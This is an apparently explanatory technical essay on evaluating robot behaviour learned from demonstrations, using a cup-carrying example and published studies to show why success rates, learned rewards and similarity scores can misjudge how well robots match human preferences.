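# Evaluating whether robot behaviour learned from demonstrations matches human preferences

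## Demonstrations, rewards and what is being measured

Imitation learning methods teach a robot a skill using examples from an expert, usually a human operator. The operator guides the robot's arm by hand or steers it remotely, and a learning algorithm turns the recordings into a rule for acting. These methods are appealing because people can often show what they want more easily than they can write it down. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

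A robot trained from demonstrations may finish its task and still behave in ways that the people around it dislike. Evaluation against human preferences is meant to detect this and, where possible, measure it. An evaluator therefore needs some account of what people want. Researchers mostly take theirs from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

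### States, actions, rewards

The underlying model is the Markov decision process, which describes an agent acting step by step. At each step, the world is in some state *s*. For a robot arm, the state consists of the positions and speeds of its joints and the locations of objects and people. The robot takes an action *a*, such as a set of motor commands, and the world moves to a new state *s′* with a probability that depends on *s* and *a*. A reward function R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) assigns a number to that step. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state.

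The return of a run is the sum of its rewards. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, write it as

g = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less (at γ = 1 they all count the same). Chance plays a part in most runs, so the figure of interest for a policy π is its expected return, G(π). The best policy, π*, has the highest expected return, and the regret of any other policy is its shortfall:

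regret(π) = G(π*) − G(π).

Both terms use the true reward, the function that scores behaviour as the person would. The choice of reward matters because a policy with no regret under one reward function may have large regret under another.

### The cup and the seated person

A robot has to carry a full cup across a room, past someone sitting in a chair, and can take any of three routes. Each route lasts T seconds, and the robot spends D of those seconds close to the person, who dislikes both the waiting and the closeness. The person's dislike of a route is T + w·D, where w is the number of extra seconds the person would wait to avoid one second of closeness. This person's true w is 2.

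| Route | T | D | Cost at w = 2 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 14 | 3 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| C | 14 | 0 | 14 | 3 |

The robot receives a reward of −1 for every second of the run and a further −w for every second close to the chair. With γ = 1, the return of a run is its cost with the sign reversed. All three routes deliver the cup, so the success rate, the share of runs that reach the stated goal, is 100 per cent for each, although the person wants only B. Measured by return, A and C are equally bad, because A passes close to the chair and C makes a long detour that the person didn't want.

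Route B is best for any w between 1 and 5, A is best below 1, and C is best above 5. An error in the robot's estimate of w therefore changes its choice of route only if the estimate and the true value fall in different ranges.

This simplified example has a precedent. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) studied a robot that carries coffee beside a person. They modelled the person's preferences as a weighted sum of features, with weights known only to the person. In one simulation, the features were path length, the cup's height above the table and distance from the person. The robot initially gave weight only to path length and headed straight for its goal, much like route A.

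When Losey and colleagues moved on to ten human participants, they had no access to anyone's weights, so they fixed the true objective themselves, showed the participants the motion it called for, and asked them to push the robot towards it. They could then compute a cost for every run, though only relative to the objective they had chosen. They also gave participants a questionnaire about how they found the robot. The robot that learned from the pushes had lower costs than one that merely yielded to them, and participants rated it as far more understanding (5.1 against 1.7 on a seven-point scale). Participants did not find it reliably more predictable, which the costs alone would not have shown.

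Giving the person a single fixed w is a further simplification. People differ in what they want from a robot, and the same person's preferences may change, as Losey and colleagues acknowledge.

### Copying the actions

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review of the field, counts behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning as the two major classes of imitation learning. An evaluator has different things to examine in each.

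Behavioural cloning is the simpler method. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) set out the procedure in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. One collects pairs of states and demonstrated actions, picks a model with adjustable parameters (typically a neural network), picks a loss that measures how far the model's action is from the demonstrated one, and adjusts the parameters until the loss over the data is small. This produces only a policy, because the data contain no reward. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes this absence when describing such datasets. A robot that clones twenty demonstrations of route B learns a particular arc around a particular chair, and its policy contains no w.

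The known weakness of cloning is covariate shift. A small error takes the robot slightly off the demonstrated path, where it has less training data to guide it, so it makes further errors and they compound. One remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, in which the robot runs its policy, an expert gives the correct actions for the states it reached, and the policy is retrained on the enlarged data. Because errors compound, training loss is a poor guide to behaviour, and the evaluator has to run the policy and observe what the robot does. *Physical AI* warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the robot's own actions determine what it sees next.

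### Inferring the reward

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Most algorithms for it alternate between adjusting the reward to explain the demonstrations better and adjusting a policy to do well under the current reward. They produce both a learned reward and a policy.

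Gammelli and colleagues use a drive across a city to explain the appeal of learning the expert's preferences. A robot that clones the expert's behaviour learns to turn right at one junction but not what to do at junctions the expert never visited. A robot that has inferred the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a new route that fits it. The same applies to the cup. If somebody moves the chair across the room, the cloned arc may lead straight past it, while a robot that has learned a penalty for being close can plan a new path.

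The learned weight w may be wrong, and the demonstrations are a weak check on it. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration. An expert who always takes route B shows only that w lies between 1 and 5. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change which policies are optimal, and neither does potential shaping, which adds a discounted difference of state values. Each algorithm therefore needs an extra principle for choosing among the candidate rewards. Maximum-margin methods look for a reward under which the expert clearly outperforms the alternatives. Maximum-entropy methods assume as little as possible beyond what the demonstrations imply.

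### Doing as well as the demonstrator

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that one can make guarantees about how a robot will score on the demonstrator's reward even when the demonstrations do not settle what that reward is. The paper introduced the aim, which much later work takes for granted, of finding a policy that performs about as well as the demonstrator, judged by the demonstrator's own unknown reward. Their motivating case was driving. Both could drive competently, but neither believed he could write down a reward function for driving well.

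The argument depends on features. Suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ might record whether the car has just hit something, which lane it is in, and so on. The expected return of a policy is then w·μ(π), where μ(π), the policy's feature expectations, is the vector of expected discounted totals of those quantities. Let μ(π) lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's μ_E. Then, for every weight vector of length at most 1,

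|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖·‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The bound holds for all such weights, so it holds for the true ones even if we don't know them. In the cup example, the features are total seconds and close seconds, and a demonstrator on route B has totals of 9 and 1. Any policy that also averages 9 and 1 has the same average cost as the demonstrator, 9 + w, whether w is 2 or 200.

To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng start from an arbitrary one. They find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, compute the best policy for those weights, and add it to the collection. They repeat these steps until the margin falls below ε. They note that the final weights may not be the expert's.

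This result measures the robot against the demonstrator, so if the demonstrator takes route A out of haste, a robot that matches those runs perfectly inherits a regret of 3. The result also depends on having the right features. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, objected that precise knowledge of the features is not a realistic assumption, and that the algorithm needs even their scales to be correct. The first objection seems to me more important for robots among people, where the missing feature is likely to be one nobody thought to measure. A robot with a feature for duration but none for closeness could match the demonstrator's nine seconds and spend all of them too close to the person. Abbeel and Ng proved that performance degrades gracefully when the features capture the true reward only approximately, but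 this helps little when the features omit what matters most.

Their two experiments also show how having a true reward affects the ways a policy can be evaluated. The first used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried randomly generated rewards. The algorithm never saw these rewards, but the experimenters knew them and could report each policy's performance as a fraction of the expert's. Their method came close to the expert with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied actions. The second experiment used a driving simulator, in which one of the experimenters demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, including a "nasty" style of hitting as many cars as possible. Nobody had specified a true reward for driving, so they could not score the policies in the same way. Instead, they judged by inspection that the algorithm had imitated every style,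 and they compared feature expectations. In the "nice" style, for example, the feature expectation for the right-hand lane was 0.598 for the demonstrator and 0.604 for the learned policy.

### What each measure needs

Even when the true reward is known, there is more than one thing to measure. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) consider the distance between the learned and true rewards, the agreement between the learned policy and the expert's, and the difference in value between the two policies under the true reward. They favour the last, since two policies may differ in only one state and that state may be the one that matters. In the cup example, these measures can disagree. A learned w of 4.9 misses the true value by 2.9 and still sends the robot along B, while a learned w of 0.9 misses by only 1.1 but sends it along A. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement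 Learning* (2026) likewise uses separate error measures for the quality of the imitation and the recovery of the reward.

Gleave and colleagues point out that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. Without one, the evidence has to come from people or from the task itself. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) sorts evaluations in its field by whether they examine the algorithm, the user's experience, or both. Recent robot benchmarks also mix the two. *The Imitator Game* (2026) computes success rates and the share of sub-goals reached in simulation, but relies on people to judge success on real hardware and to choose between pairs of runs. *R2S-Eval* (2026) ranks policies by preferences over videos of simulated runs instead of by success rate. The preferences come from a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text.

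The table lists the main types of measure. A held-out reward is a true reward that the evaluator uses only for scoring and never shows to the learner. A simulated user is a program that answers as a person with a known reward would.

| Measure | True reward | Learned reward | Simulator | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | No | No | Or a real robot | Only if no automatic check exists |
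| Return or regret under a held-out reward | Yes | No | Usually | No |
| Held-out choices and test questions | Only for a simulated user | Yes | No | Yes, or a simulated user |
| Distance between reward functions | Yes, or a stand-in | Yes | No, but a sample of transitions | No |
| Ratings of appropriateness | No | No | Or a real robot | Yes |
| Side-by-side comparison of runs | No | No | Or a real robot | Yes, or a model as judge |

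A cloned policy has no learned reward, so the two measures that require one cannot be used, and an evaluator can learn about the clone only from its behaviour. Applying inverse reinforcement learning to the runs of a clone that reliably takes route B would only show that w lies between 1 and 5, which was already known from the demonstrations, and the robot does not use w to choose its movements.

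## Why completing the demonstrated task is weak evidence

Success rate is usually the easiest of these measures to collect. A high success rate shows that a robot can do the task under the test conditions, but it is much weaker evidence that the robot does the task the way people want, or that it would continue to do so under other conditions. There are several separate reasons for this, and each needs a different check.

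### One bit per run

Task completion only measures whether a run reaches the goal, so running the robot more often doesn't help the evaluator judge whether its behaviour matches human preferences. After ten thousand runs of the cup task, the evaluator would be very sure that routes A, B and C always succeed, but still wouldn't know which one people prefer.

An evaluator might instead count a delivery only if the robot keeps away from the chair. If the rule allows no seconds close to the chair, only route C passes, although the person dislikes it as much as route A. If the rule allows one close second, routes B and C both pass. A limit on closeness therefore cannot single out route B by itself. Adding a ten-second time limit would leave only route B, but an evaluator who knew to pick those two limits would already know how the person trades time against closeness.

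In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) collected progress scores and preferences for the same runs, so their data show how often the two diverge. They tested seven general-purpose policies, which follow written instructions on a standard robot arm, at seven universities. For each of 612 comparisons, a central server drew two policies at random. The evaluator arranged a scene, wrote an instruction and ran the policies one after the other from closely matched starting conditions, without knowing which policies they were. The evaluator then scored each run from 0 (no progress) to 100 (task completed), chose the policy they preferred and explained the choice in their own words. Evaluators decided for themselves what to base their preferences on.

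In 11 per cent of the pairs, the evaluator preferred the policy with the lower score, or preferred one policy even though the scores were equal. The evaluators' comments on pairs with equal scores describe differences that the scores didn't reflect. In one pair, both policies moved a computer mouse as instructed, but one did it at the first attempt and the other dropped the mouse early and had to pick it up again. In another, both took an object out of a bowl and earned full marks, and the evaluator preferred the policy that put the object down on the table beside the bowl, which seemed more natural. In a third, both policies lifted a cup and set it down instead of pushing it, but one then returned to its starting pose while the other kept grabbing at the cup.

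Some of these comments concern manner, and others concern differences in competence that the score was too coarse to reflect. In one pair, neither policy put a cloth on a screwdriver, but one got the cloth nearer to the objects on the table. The 11 per cent therefore does not measure only how often people care about how a robot does a task. The evaluators were also testing robot arms in laboratories, with nobody sitting in the robot's path.

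Even so, the figure probably understates the problem for more capable robots. Atreya and colleagues found that the policies often froze or failed, especially with tools and cloth. When one policy gets halfway through a task and the other doesn't move, the preference and the score will nearly always agree. As robots improve, both runs in a pair will more often score 100, and any preference between them must then rest on something the score doesn't measure. Recording only success or failure would also produce more ties than scoring from 0 to 100.

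### Rewards that agree until the room changes

Suppose the robot takes route B every time and the person is content. The learned w could still be anywhere between 1 and 5. Gleave and colleagues make this kind of argument against the rollout method, which judges a learned reward by training a policy on it and examining that policy's runs.

Their example has three states, A, B and C (unrelated to the three routes). The person prefers A to B and B to C, but the robot has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as the robot can reach A, it goes there, as the person wants. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the person's least favourite state. The learned reward was wrong from the start, but the test never made the robot choose between B and C. Gleave and colleagues call such a result a false positive.

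The same thing can happen with the cup. Suppose the robot has learned a w of 1.5, while the person's true w is still 2. Route B is best under both values. Then a suitcase blocks route B, and someone moves the chair so that route A involves five close seconds instead of four. Under the robot's learned reward, route A costs 6 + 1.5 × 5 = 13.5 and route C costs 14, so the robot takes A. For the person, route A costs 6 + 2 × 5 = 16 and C still costs 14, so the robot delivers the cup with a regret of 2.

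If the suitcase had blocked route B and the chair had stayed where it was, the error would have done no harm, because the person minded the original A and C equally. A robot with a learned w of 4.9, much further from the truth than 1.5, would have chosen C correctly. Changing the environment is the usual remedy, but it exposes a wrong reward only if the change forces a choice on which the learned and true rewards differ.

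### Cues that coincided with the goal

An error in w at least concerns a quantity the person cares about. A robot can also learn to respond to something irrelevant that happened to be present whenever the behaviour was good, which researchers call causal confusion. If the person sat in the same blue chair in every demonstration, the robot might learn to keep clear of blue chairs. It would take route B in every test that used the same furniture. If the person sat on a stool instead, the robot would avoid the empty chair and might pass right beside the stool, but it would still deliver the cup.

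In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) credit Tien and colleagues (2023) with finding that learned rewards often depend on such features. To measure the effect, Hwang and colleagues simulated tasks with a red cube and a blue cube of different sizes, in which the robot had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger one. Within each task, the larger cube was always the same colour during training. The learning algorithm received pairs of runs, one with each cube, and a label favouring the run with the larger cube. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours and counted how often the learned reward was higher for the right run. Guessing would be right half the time.

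The table gives results, in per cent, for rewards learned from camera images. The first two columns of figures are for a reward trained on a single task. The other two are for rewards trained on all four tasks together, first without and then with a stated reason for each preference.

| Task | One task, original colours | One task, colours swapped | Four tasks, colours swapped | Four tasks with reasons, colours swapped |
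|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 83 | 17 | 53 | 96 |
| Push | 100 | 61 | 87 | 100 |
| Place | 98 | 46 | 83 | 100 |
| Pull | 100 | 5 | 59 | 98 |

In the pulling task, the learned reward made no mistakes with the original colours, so an evaluator would have had no reason to doubt it. With the colours swapped, it was right 5 per cent of the time. Guessing would have scored about 50 per cent, so a score this low means the reward was following colour almost every time. When the robot received numerical descriptions of the scene instead of images, accuracy on pulling fell less, from 100 to 87 per cent, but accuracy on picking still fell from 98 to 54 per cent.

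The cue can also be in the background. In another experiment, the better runs of a pushing task had a blue background and the worse ones a grey one. After Hwang and colleagues swapped the backgrounds, a reward trained on that task alone ranked 23 per cent of pairs correctly.

Training on four tasks helped because the larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the other two, which made colour a less reliable guide. Giving reasons such as "the cube is larger" helped more. The method converts the reason into a direction in the space where it represents runs, and trains the reward so that differences along that direction account for the preference. More ordinary data helped much less. The competing methods improved only marginally as the number of comparisons per task rose from 200 to 2,000, as expected, since every additional comparison contained the same coincidence.

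The experiments took place in simulation, with a program supplying error-free labels and reasons. The training data were comparisons, not demonstrations, and Hwang and colleagues deliberately created a perfect correlation. The results therefore show how badly a reward can fail after passing its tests, but not how often this happens in practice. Demonstrations can have the same problem, because a demonstrator who always works in one kitchen unintentionally keeps many things constant. To check for this, an evaluator can list what never varied in the demonstrations and change those things one at a time.

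### Demonstrating one thing and preferring another

The demonstrations themselves may also misrepresent people's preferences, because people in control may not behave the way they would like a machine to behave towards them.

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, studied this with 15 students in a driving simulator. In the first session the students drove a 9.6-mile route with a steering wheel and pedals. In the second they sat as passengers while the car drove parts of the route in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's, and their own. Nobody told them that their own driving was among the four. The researchers changed the scenery and the order of the tasks, and smoothed out some sideways wobble, because people in a pilot study had recognised themselves from their difficulties with the controls. The students rated each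 style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers also scored each style's defensiveness from measurements such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns.

On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), and nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one of the four test tasks. On each task, between 80 and 93 per cent preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but between 46 and 67 per cent were wrong about which one that was. The defensiveness of the style they thought was their own had a correlation of 0.86 with the defensiveness of the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with that of their actual style.

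Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive themselves. The correlations would look much the same if people instead assumed that they drove in whichever style they liked best. Either way, a recording of someone's driving is unreliable evidence of how they want to be driven.

The p-value overstates the strength of the evidence because the test pooled four tasks and so counted each of the 15 students several times. The difference was significant on only two tasks. On another, where a slow car ahead forced a lane change, the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving. One participant complained that the car left more room than they would have, although it was replaying that participant's own manoeuvre.

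In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) later found a similar result with better equipment, a simulator with a full car cabin on a moving platform. Ten of their 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness, leaving 32. They drove along a winding rural road, supposedly to get to know it, while the simulator secretly recorded their steering. They then rode along the same road in four driving styles. Average ratings for ride comfort, out of ten, were 8.4 for a passive style, 7.9 for one that followed the centre of the lane, 7.1 for the replay of the participant's own steering and 5.8 for a sporty style. Participants also trusted the passive style more than the replay.

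This is not an exact replication of the earlier study, because the computer controlled the speed throughout and only the steering differed between drivers. A replay also reproduces any clumsiness in the original steering, whereas the other three styles came from a controller, so participants may have rated the replay lower for its roughness as well as its style.

Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), however, state in *Should my automated car drive as I do?* that studies agree on the benefits, including comfort, of a car that mimics its driver's style. *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation* describes drivers who preferred an automated system even though its lane changes were quite unlike their own, but it explains this by their preference for not having to intervene, so the result is little evidence of which lane changes they like. The studies by Basu and colleagues and by Haselberger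 and colleagues are small, but they compared how people actually drove with what those same people preferred as passengers, which is enough reason to check whether the two match instead of assuming it.

The gap may well be wider for a robot among people. The students were both drivers and passengers, whereas the person who demonstrates how to carry a cup is usually not the person in the chair. A demonstrator with steady hands might use route A every day without thinking about it. Testing the robot against held-back demonstrations would not reveal the problem, because those would follow route A too.

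Even demonstrators who have the right preference may fail to show it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe somebody teaching a robot to carry coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and passes a laptop at varying distances, although they do care about the laptop. The robot cannot tell from this whether the distance was unimportant or the person was busy with other things. Merker and colleagues model the probability of a demonstrated trajectory τ as

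P(τ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)),

where φᵢ is a feature such as distance to the laptop, θᵢ is its weight in the person's true reward, and βᵢ is the attention that the demonstrator gave to it. The two unknowns appear only as a product. If βᵢ is close to zero, every value of θᵢ explains the demonstrations equally well.

Their remedy is to look for features that vary unusually widely across the demonstrations, tell the person which feature the robot is uncertain about, and ask for more demonstrations. In a study with 12 participants and a real robot arm, the learned reward improved slightly when the robot named the neglected feature (by 0.021 on a normalised scale). It became slightly worse when the robot only asked for more demonstrations (−0.018) or when participants first watched the robot act on what it had learned (−0.016). The researchers gave extra weight to the named feature only in the condition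 where the robot had named it, so part of the difference may come from the weighting. The result after watching should still worry an evaluator, because participants knew all four aims of the task and had seen the robot perform it, yet their further demonstrations did not supply what was missing.

### When a failed run shows a lack of skill

An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake of taking a failed or unpleasant run as proof that the robot has learned the wrong preferences. Gleave and colleagues call it a false negative of the rollout method when the learned reward matches what the user wants but the training algorithm has not found a policy that does well on it.

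Two robots can both take route A for different reasons. One has learned the correct value, w = 2. Under its learned reward, route A costs 14 and route B costs 11, so its policy is not optimal for the reward it was trained on, and further training might correct this. The other robot has learned w = 0.9. Under its learned reward, route A costs 9.6 and route B costs 9.9, so it already takes the route it rates best, and more training would only make it take the wrong route more reliably. Both robots have a success rate of 100 per cent and a regret of 3. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to score their runs under the learned reward as well as the true one.

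Outside such a small example, nobody knows the best return the robot could achieve under its learned reward. The demonstrations can serve as a reference if the robot can physically follow them. If they score clearly higher under the learned reward than the robot's own runs, training has not found the best behaviour under that reward. If the robot's runs score as high or higher and people still dislike them, the learned reward is the most likely cause. In simulation, an evaluator can also run the same training algorithm on a reward known to be correct. If the robot still fails, the algorithm is at least part of the problem.

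Hwang and colleagues separated the two questions by checking each learned reward on pairs of runs before training any policy on it. They then used the rewards to train policies from the same kind of recorded data, and the rewards that had ranked more pairs correctly generally led to higher success rates. Checking the reward first guards against errors that cancel out. For example, a robot with a learned w of 0.9 and a poor training algorithm might end up on route B by accident, and its runs alone would not reveal either problem.

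These checks can't be run on cloned policies, so the evaluator needs situations in which the desired behaviour takes little skill. Atreya and colleagues used a language model to compile evaluators' comments into a report on the strongest policy they tested. According to the report, the policy failed to keep an eraser in contact with a board, which may well have been due to poor dexterity. It also moved when told to do absolutely nothing. Keeping still takes no dexterity, so the second failure must have another cause, perhaps the way the policy handles instructions or training data with no examples of a robot at rest.

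In the cup example, the evaluator might first record how closely the robot passes the chair on each run. If the distance is short and nearly constant, the robot has probably learned to pass at that distance. If the distance varies widely, the robot may be unable to control it, or may have learned that distance doesn't matter. Merker and colleagues found the same ambiguity in human demonstrations. The evaluator can then slow the robot down, empty the cup and clear the floor. If the robot still strays close to the chair, and the same hardware keeps a set distance when an engineer commands it to, poor control is no longer a good explanation.

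## Scoring the policy with a held-out reward in simulation

Most of these difficulties arise because the evaluator doesn't know exactly what the person wants. In a simulator, the evaluator can define this in advance with a reward function, train the robot without giving it access to that function, and then use the function to score the robot's behaviour. The score is exact, but it measures how well the robot satisfies the preferences of an invented person.

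### The procedure

The evaluator first chooses the true reward, though benchmarks usually supply one. In the cup example, the reward is −1 for each second and another −2 for each second spent close to the chair.

Researchers then produce demonstrations that suit this reward, usually by training a reinforcement learning agent on it and recording the agent's runs. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) did this for five simulated walking and running robots. They used 11 runs per task and kept only every twentieth state-action pair to make the tasks harder. In a very small environment, the demonstrator can be perfect. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built a set of tiny test environments and computed the best policy for some of them by value iteration, an algorithm that calculates exactly how much reward an agent can still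 earn from each state.

The evaluator must then hide the true reward from the learner, which may use the demonstrations and the simulator but nothing calculated from that reward. It is easy to break this rule while tuning, because imitation algorithms have dozens of settings and the obvious way to choose between them is to keep whichever combination scores best on the true reward. Orsini and colleagues report the 95th percentile of scores over randomly drawn settings, which they say is roughly what one could expect from the best of 13 combinations. Such scores are reasonable for comparing algorithms, but they overestimate what a user would get, because someone with a real robot and no true reward couldn't tell which of the 13 was best.

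After training, the evaluator runs the policy many times and averages the returns. Chance affects both the runs and the training, so the evaluator also has to repeat the training with different random seeds. Freire and colleagues trained each algorithm with 15 seeds. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) used ten for their main experiments and reported the mean of the middle half of the results, which is less sensitive to outliers. That makes sense when comparing learning algorithms, but if two robots out of ten learned to brush past the chair, this mean could leave both out. An evaluator interested in preferences should also look at the worst seeds.

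The timing of the scoring also matters. Orsini and colleagues scored each policy at ten points during training, with 50 runs each time, and averaged the ten results, which favours algorithms that learn quickly. To find out how the finished robot behaves, one should score only the final policy.

### Five ways to report the same run

*Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) reviews the scores that researchers use when the true reward is known. Besides the return and the regret, which it calls absolute regret, these include relative reward, which is the policy's return divided by the best possible return, and relative regret, which is 1 minus relative reward. When returns are negative, as they are for the cup, one has to invert the ratio, and when they can have either sign, one has to rescale them first.

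Many papers instead scale the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and a good one gets 1. Suppose a robot issuing random motor commands wanders for 45 seconds, spending eight of them close to the chair, and its cost is 61. The table compares the possible scores, with B as the demonstrator's route.

| Score | Formula | Route B | Route A or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | G(π) | −11 | −14 |
| Absolute regret | G(π*) − G(π) | 0 | 3 |
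| Relative regret, negative returns | 1 − G(π*)/G(π) | 0 | 0.21 |
| Random policy 0, demonstrator 1 | (G(π) − G(random)) / (G(demonstrator) − G(random)) | 1 | 0.94 |
| Regret as a share of the range, three routes only | (G(π*) − G(π)) / (G(π*) − G(worst)) | 0 | 1 |

A robot that passes close to the chair every time can score 94 per cent of the demonstrator's performance because random wandering is so much worse than any sensible route. The same behaviour gets the lowest possible score when it is compared only with the three routes. Relative regret has a similar weakness. If every run began with 100 seconds of filling the cup, the relative regret of routes A and C would fall from 0.21 to 0.03, although the person would mind them just as much. Absolute regret would still be 3, which can be interpreted here as three seconds of waiting.

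The score also depends on what counts as 1. Orsini and colleagues use the expert's performance, while Freire and colleagues use the optimal policy's. If the demonstrator hurries along route A, a robot that copies this scores 1 on the expert's scale, and a robot that finds route B scores 1.06. On the optimal scale, the demonstrator and the robot that copies it both score 0.94.

*STARC* (2023) proposes ways to measure the difference between reward functions. It calculates the regret of the learned reward's best policy under the true reward, and of the true reward's best policy under the learned reward, divides each by the range of possible returns, and averages the two. Suppose the robot has learned w = 5.2 and so takes route C. Under the true reward, the normalised regret of C is 1. Under the learned reward, route B has a return of −14.2 and C has a return of −14, so the regret of taking B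 is 0.2 out of a range of 12.8, or about 0.02. The average is 0.51. This is a reasonable measure of how far two rewards disagree, but only the regret under the true reward measures how the robot's choice affects the person.

### Separating bad rewards from bad training

The rollout method scores a policy trained on a learned reward. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) warns that this method can give false negatives, in which the policy scores poorly because of a problem with its training rather than with the reward.

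One check available in a simulator is to compare the policy with an agent trained on a reward known to be correct. Cao and colleagues plot such an agent as an "oracle" beside their results. In one of their tests, a robot arm had to press a button after learning from comparisons of which 10 per cent were wrong. The oracle succeeded in 100 per cent of runs and a standard method in 16 per cent. Since the agent could learn the task with the correct reward, the fault must lie in the learned reward, which might rank behaviour wrongly or be hard to learn from.

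The other check is to use an environment small enough for value iteration, which finds the best policy exactly. Freire and colleagues designed one to expose a fault in an early form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The agent can reach its goal by a safe path in two steps or try a shortcut, which succeeds half the time and otherwise leads to a reward of −100. The algorithm assumes that a demonstrator can choose any sequence of states, so it can overrate the shortcut because of its best outcome. If value iteration then chooses the shortcut, the evaluator can rule out policy training as the cause.

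The two kinds of failure can also reinforce each other. Some algorithms learn from comparisons between runs of the policy they are currently training. Freire and colleagues describe a case in which the robot happens upon an excellent state it has never seen before. The learned reward for that state is more or less random, and probably lower than the reward for a mediocre state the robot already knows. The robot then learns to avoid the excellent state, so it never collects the comparisons that would correct the reward. It makes little sense to attribute such a failure to only one half of the system.

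### Moving the robot to another room

The remedy for false positives is to test the policy trained on the learned reward in an altered environment. Gleave and colleagues credit Fu and colleagues with this refinement and use it in their own maze experiment.

The cup example shows why one room is not enough. Suppose that one robot has learned w = 1.03 and another w = 5.2, while the true value is still 2. One can also compare the learned weights with the true ones directly. A common measure, which Wilde and Alonso-Mora call alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors:

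α(w′, w) = (w′ · w) / (‖w′‖ ‖w‖).

It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. For the cup, the vectors are (1, w), since each second of the run has a weight of 1. The second room in the table has only two routes, one with T = 8 and D = 4 and the other with T = 13 and D = 1. The person's costs for them are 16 and 15.

| | Learned w = 1.03 | Learned w = 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the true weights | 0.95 | 0.96 |
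| Choice in the first room | B | C |
| Regret in the first room | 0 | 3 |
| Choice in the second room | T = 8, D = 4 | T = 13, D = 1 |
| Regret in the second room | 1 | 0 |

The robot that does worse in the first room scores slightly better on cosine similarity, and the one with lower regret in the first room does worse in the second. An evaluator who had used either measure alone would not have seen these disagreements.

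The new room also has to be a fair test. Freire and colleagues include an environment shaped like a branching tree, with rewards only at the tips. The demonstrator starts at the root and goes to the best tip, but the robot starts on another branch, where no demonstration went. The robot can reach two tips from there, and the demonstrations don't show which is better. A low score in this environment mostly reflects that missing information, which comparisons could supply, rather than how well the algorithm used the demonstrations.

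### Wilde and Alonso-Mora's results

Wilde and Alonso-Mora show that these disagreements also occur beyond small examples. They begin with a robot that moves at constant speed along Dubins paths, which are smooth routes for a vehicle that can't turn on the spot. The robot chooses how tightly to turn. The simulated user cares equally about path length and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), so the true weights are (0.5, 0.5). Two estimates, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), err by the same amount in opposite directions. Both have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true weights and a mean squared error of 0.01.

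| | Estimate (0.4, 0.6) | Estimate (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| First goal: relative reward | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| First goal: absolute regret | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Second goal: relative reward | 0.95 | 1 |
| Second goal: absolute regret | 0.17 | 0 |

The paper prints the relative reward as .1, which must be a misprint for 1, since the path earns as much as the best one (−3.39). The estimate (0.4, 0.6) is better with the first goal and worse with the second, although the user and the estimates are the same in both cases.

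They then prove two theorems. The first shows that whenever the cosine similarity between the learned and true weights is below 1, however close, the difference in reward between the best path and the learned one has no upper limit. In the cup example, suppose the learned w is 1.9 and the true w is 2. One route down a long corridor takes d seconds, all close to the person, and another takes 2.95d seconds but stays clear. The robot calculates costs of 2.9d and 2.95d and takes the close route. The person's costs are 3d and 2.95d, so the regret is 0.05d, which grows with the length of the corridor.

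The second theorem is that even if the learned weights earn a high relative reward in training, there are test environments in which no relative reward above 0 can be guaranteed. In the cup example, suppose the fastest route through the training room is also the one that stays furthest from the chair. Every positive w then earns a perfect score, including a w of 10,000. In another room, a robot with that weight would take a two-hour detour to avoid spending one second close to the person.

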